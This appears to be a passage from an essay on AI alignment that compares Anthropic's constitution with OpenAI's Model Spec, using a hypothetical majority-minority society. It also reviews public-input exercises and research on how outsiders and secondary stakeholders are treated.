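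What a disagreement among raters means depends on their role. If raters are extending the developer's judgement, a minority that disagrees has probably made a mistake, and the developer can ignore it. If raters have authority, the minority are like voters who lost, and the developer owes them a fair procedure. Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality that raters judge. A developer could then use experts to check medical facts and a representative panel to decide what counts as offensive. Even a perfectly representative panel of the society in the running example would have 60 members of A for every 40 of B, so A could still outvote B.

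### The developers' published rules

Some developers now use written documents as well as ratings to set a model's aims. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and published a long new version in January 2026. OpenAI publishes and often revises a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the December 2025 Model Spec.

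| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions the model follows | Anthropic's, those of operators (who build products on Claude) and those of users | OpenAI's, those of developers (who build products on its models) and those of users |
| Other people's interests | Claude weighs them but does not take these people's instructions | The model must not help to harm them seriously, and does not take their instructions |
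| Limits that no user can lift | Seven absolute bans, including one on help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people | Top-level rules and red lines, including bans on help with forced labour, persecution and mass surveillance |
| Illegitimate power | An absolute ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society | A red line against using models to exclude people, undermine their autonomy or erode their part in civic life |
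| Animals | Claude weighs the interests of non-human beings if those interests matter morally | No comparable instruction |
| AI systems | Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as an open question | OpenAI leaves open whether its models are conscious and forbids them to pursue their own survival as a goal |

Both companies separate the right to instruct a model from the right to have one's interests considered, much as the first section separated principals from parties with standing. In Anthropic's example, Claude negotiates for a client and should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but should not represent the other side's interests. Anthropic's constitution sets no weight like the *w* that determined whether B was safe, so Claude has to judge case by case how much an outsider's loss should count against a user's gain.

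OpenAI relies more on prohibitions. It tells its models not to adopt goals beyond those that follow from their instructions, and not to act as enforcers of law or morality. Outsiders' interests therefore count mainly where a rule forbids harming them. This makes a model more predictable, but it gives outsiders less protection from harms that no rule covers.

Suppose A's members ask each company's model to plan how to introduce Rule. OpenAI's red lines seem to cover the request directly, since A would decide where B's members work and would take away their vote. Under Anthropic's constitution, the answer depends on whether Rule counts as illegitimate. Anthropic tells Claude to ask whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A could cite a lawful 60 to 40 vote, but B's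 members would have no way to hold A to account afterwards. Anthropic reserves its absolute bans for flagrant cases, so if Claude was unsure whether this case was flagrant, it would have to rely on its general judgement.

The constitution's ban on illegitimate power also applies to Anthropic. Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have usually needed, and wants Claude to refuse as they might. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains Claude, so the ban protects others from Anthropic only as long as Anthropic keeps it in place.

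Anthropic's absolute bans limit what Claude may do but do not give it a goal to promote, and OpenAI instructs its model not to enforce morality. So if the society already lives under Rule, neither company's model has a duty to free B.

A developer's published rules do not show how its models actually behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their own developers' published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. Other AI models judged the answers, and the tests covered rules of every kind and were not designed to compare how models treat users and outsiders. There appears to be no published test of whether a model refuses to help a lawful majority subjugate a minority. Members of such a minority could read the rules but would find it hard to check whether a model had followed them in someone else's private conversation. LaCroix calls this non-verifiability, a term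 from economics for cases where a third party, such as a court or regulator, cannot confirm what an agent did.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample was broadly representative by age, sex, income and region, but the organisers left out people unfamiliar with AI. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements and propose new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

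Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and the organisers favoured statements that did well in every group over those that merely had the most votes overall. Their measure, group-aware consensus, multiplies together the shares of each group that agree. Suppose 90 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B support a statement that favours A. It would pass a single vote with 56 per cent, but its consensus score is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports scores 0.49. Like Nash's product of gains, this measure makes it hard for a large group to override a small one's near-unanimous objection. It protects the small group only if its members take part and vote alike.

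The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or technically unworkable, merged similar ones, and turned the rest into principles for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's existing one, and the public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so neither view became a principle, and the procedure left this question unresolved even though it is one of the most important in the strong case.

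Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes, such as those about age or disability, when answering questions about people. The people described in the questions are neither users nor customers, so the result is some evidence, though limited, that public input can improve how a model treats outsiders. Anthropic kept its own constitution but later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

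For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank several possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. It compared their choices with what its Model Spec implied, as applied by one of its own models, and turned the disagreements into proposed changes. People mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals and postponed one that would have allowed erotic content for adults, pending more research. It rejected another that would have let models tailor political content to individuals, because it risked large-scale political targeting.

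In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used the participants as evidence and kept the authority for itself. Its reason for the rejection was plausible, since targeted propaganda could harm people who never took part. But the same authority also lets the company overrule the public when the public wants to protect outsiders. OpenAI does not appear to have published a test of whether the resulting changes affected how its models treat people outside the conversation.

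Neither exercise set out to find the people most exposed to a model's effects. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) point out that efforts to involve people in AI design usually concentrate on users and others whom a system clearly affects. They interviewed 12 people less directly connected to AI, including activists and people whose data developers use, and argue that meaningful participation requires information, then consent, then some power to change the outcome. Twelve interviews cannot show how common any complaint is, but a random sample of 1,000 people would include, on average, only one member of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, and none of the animals, future people or AI systems whose standing is in dispute.
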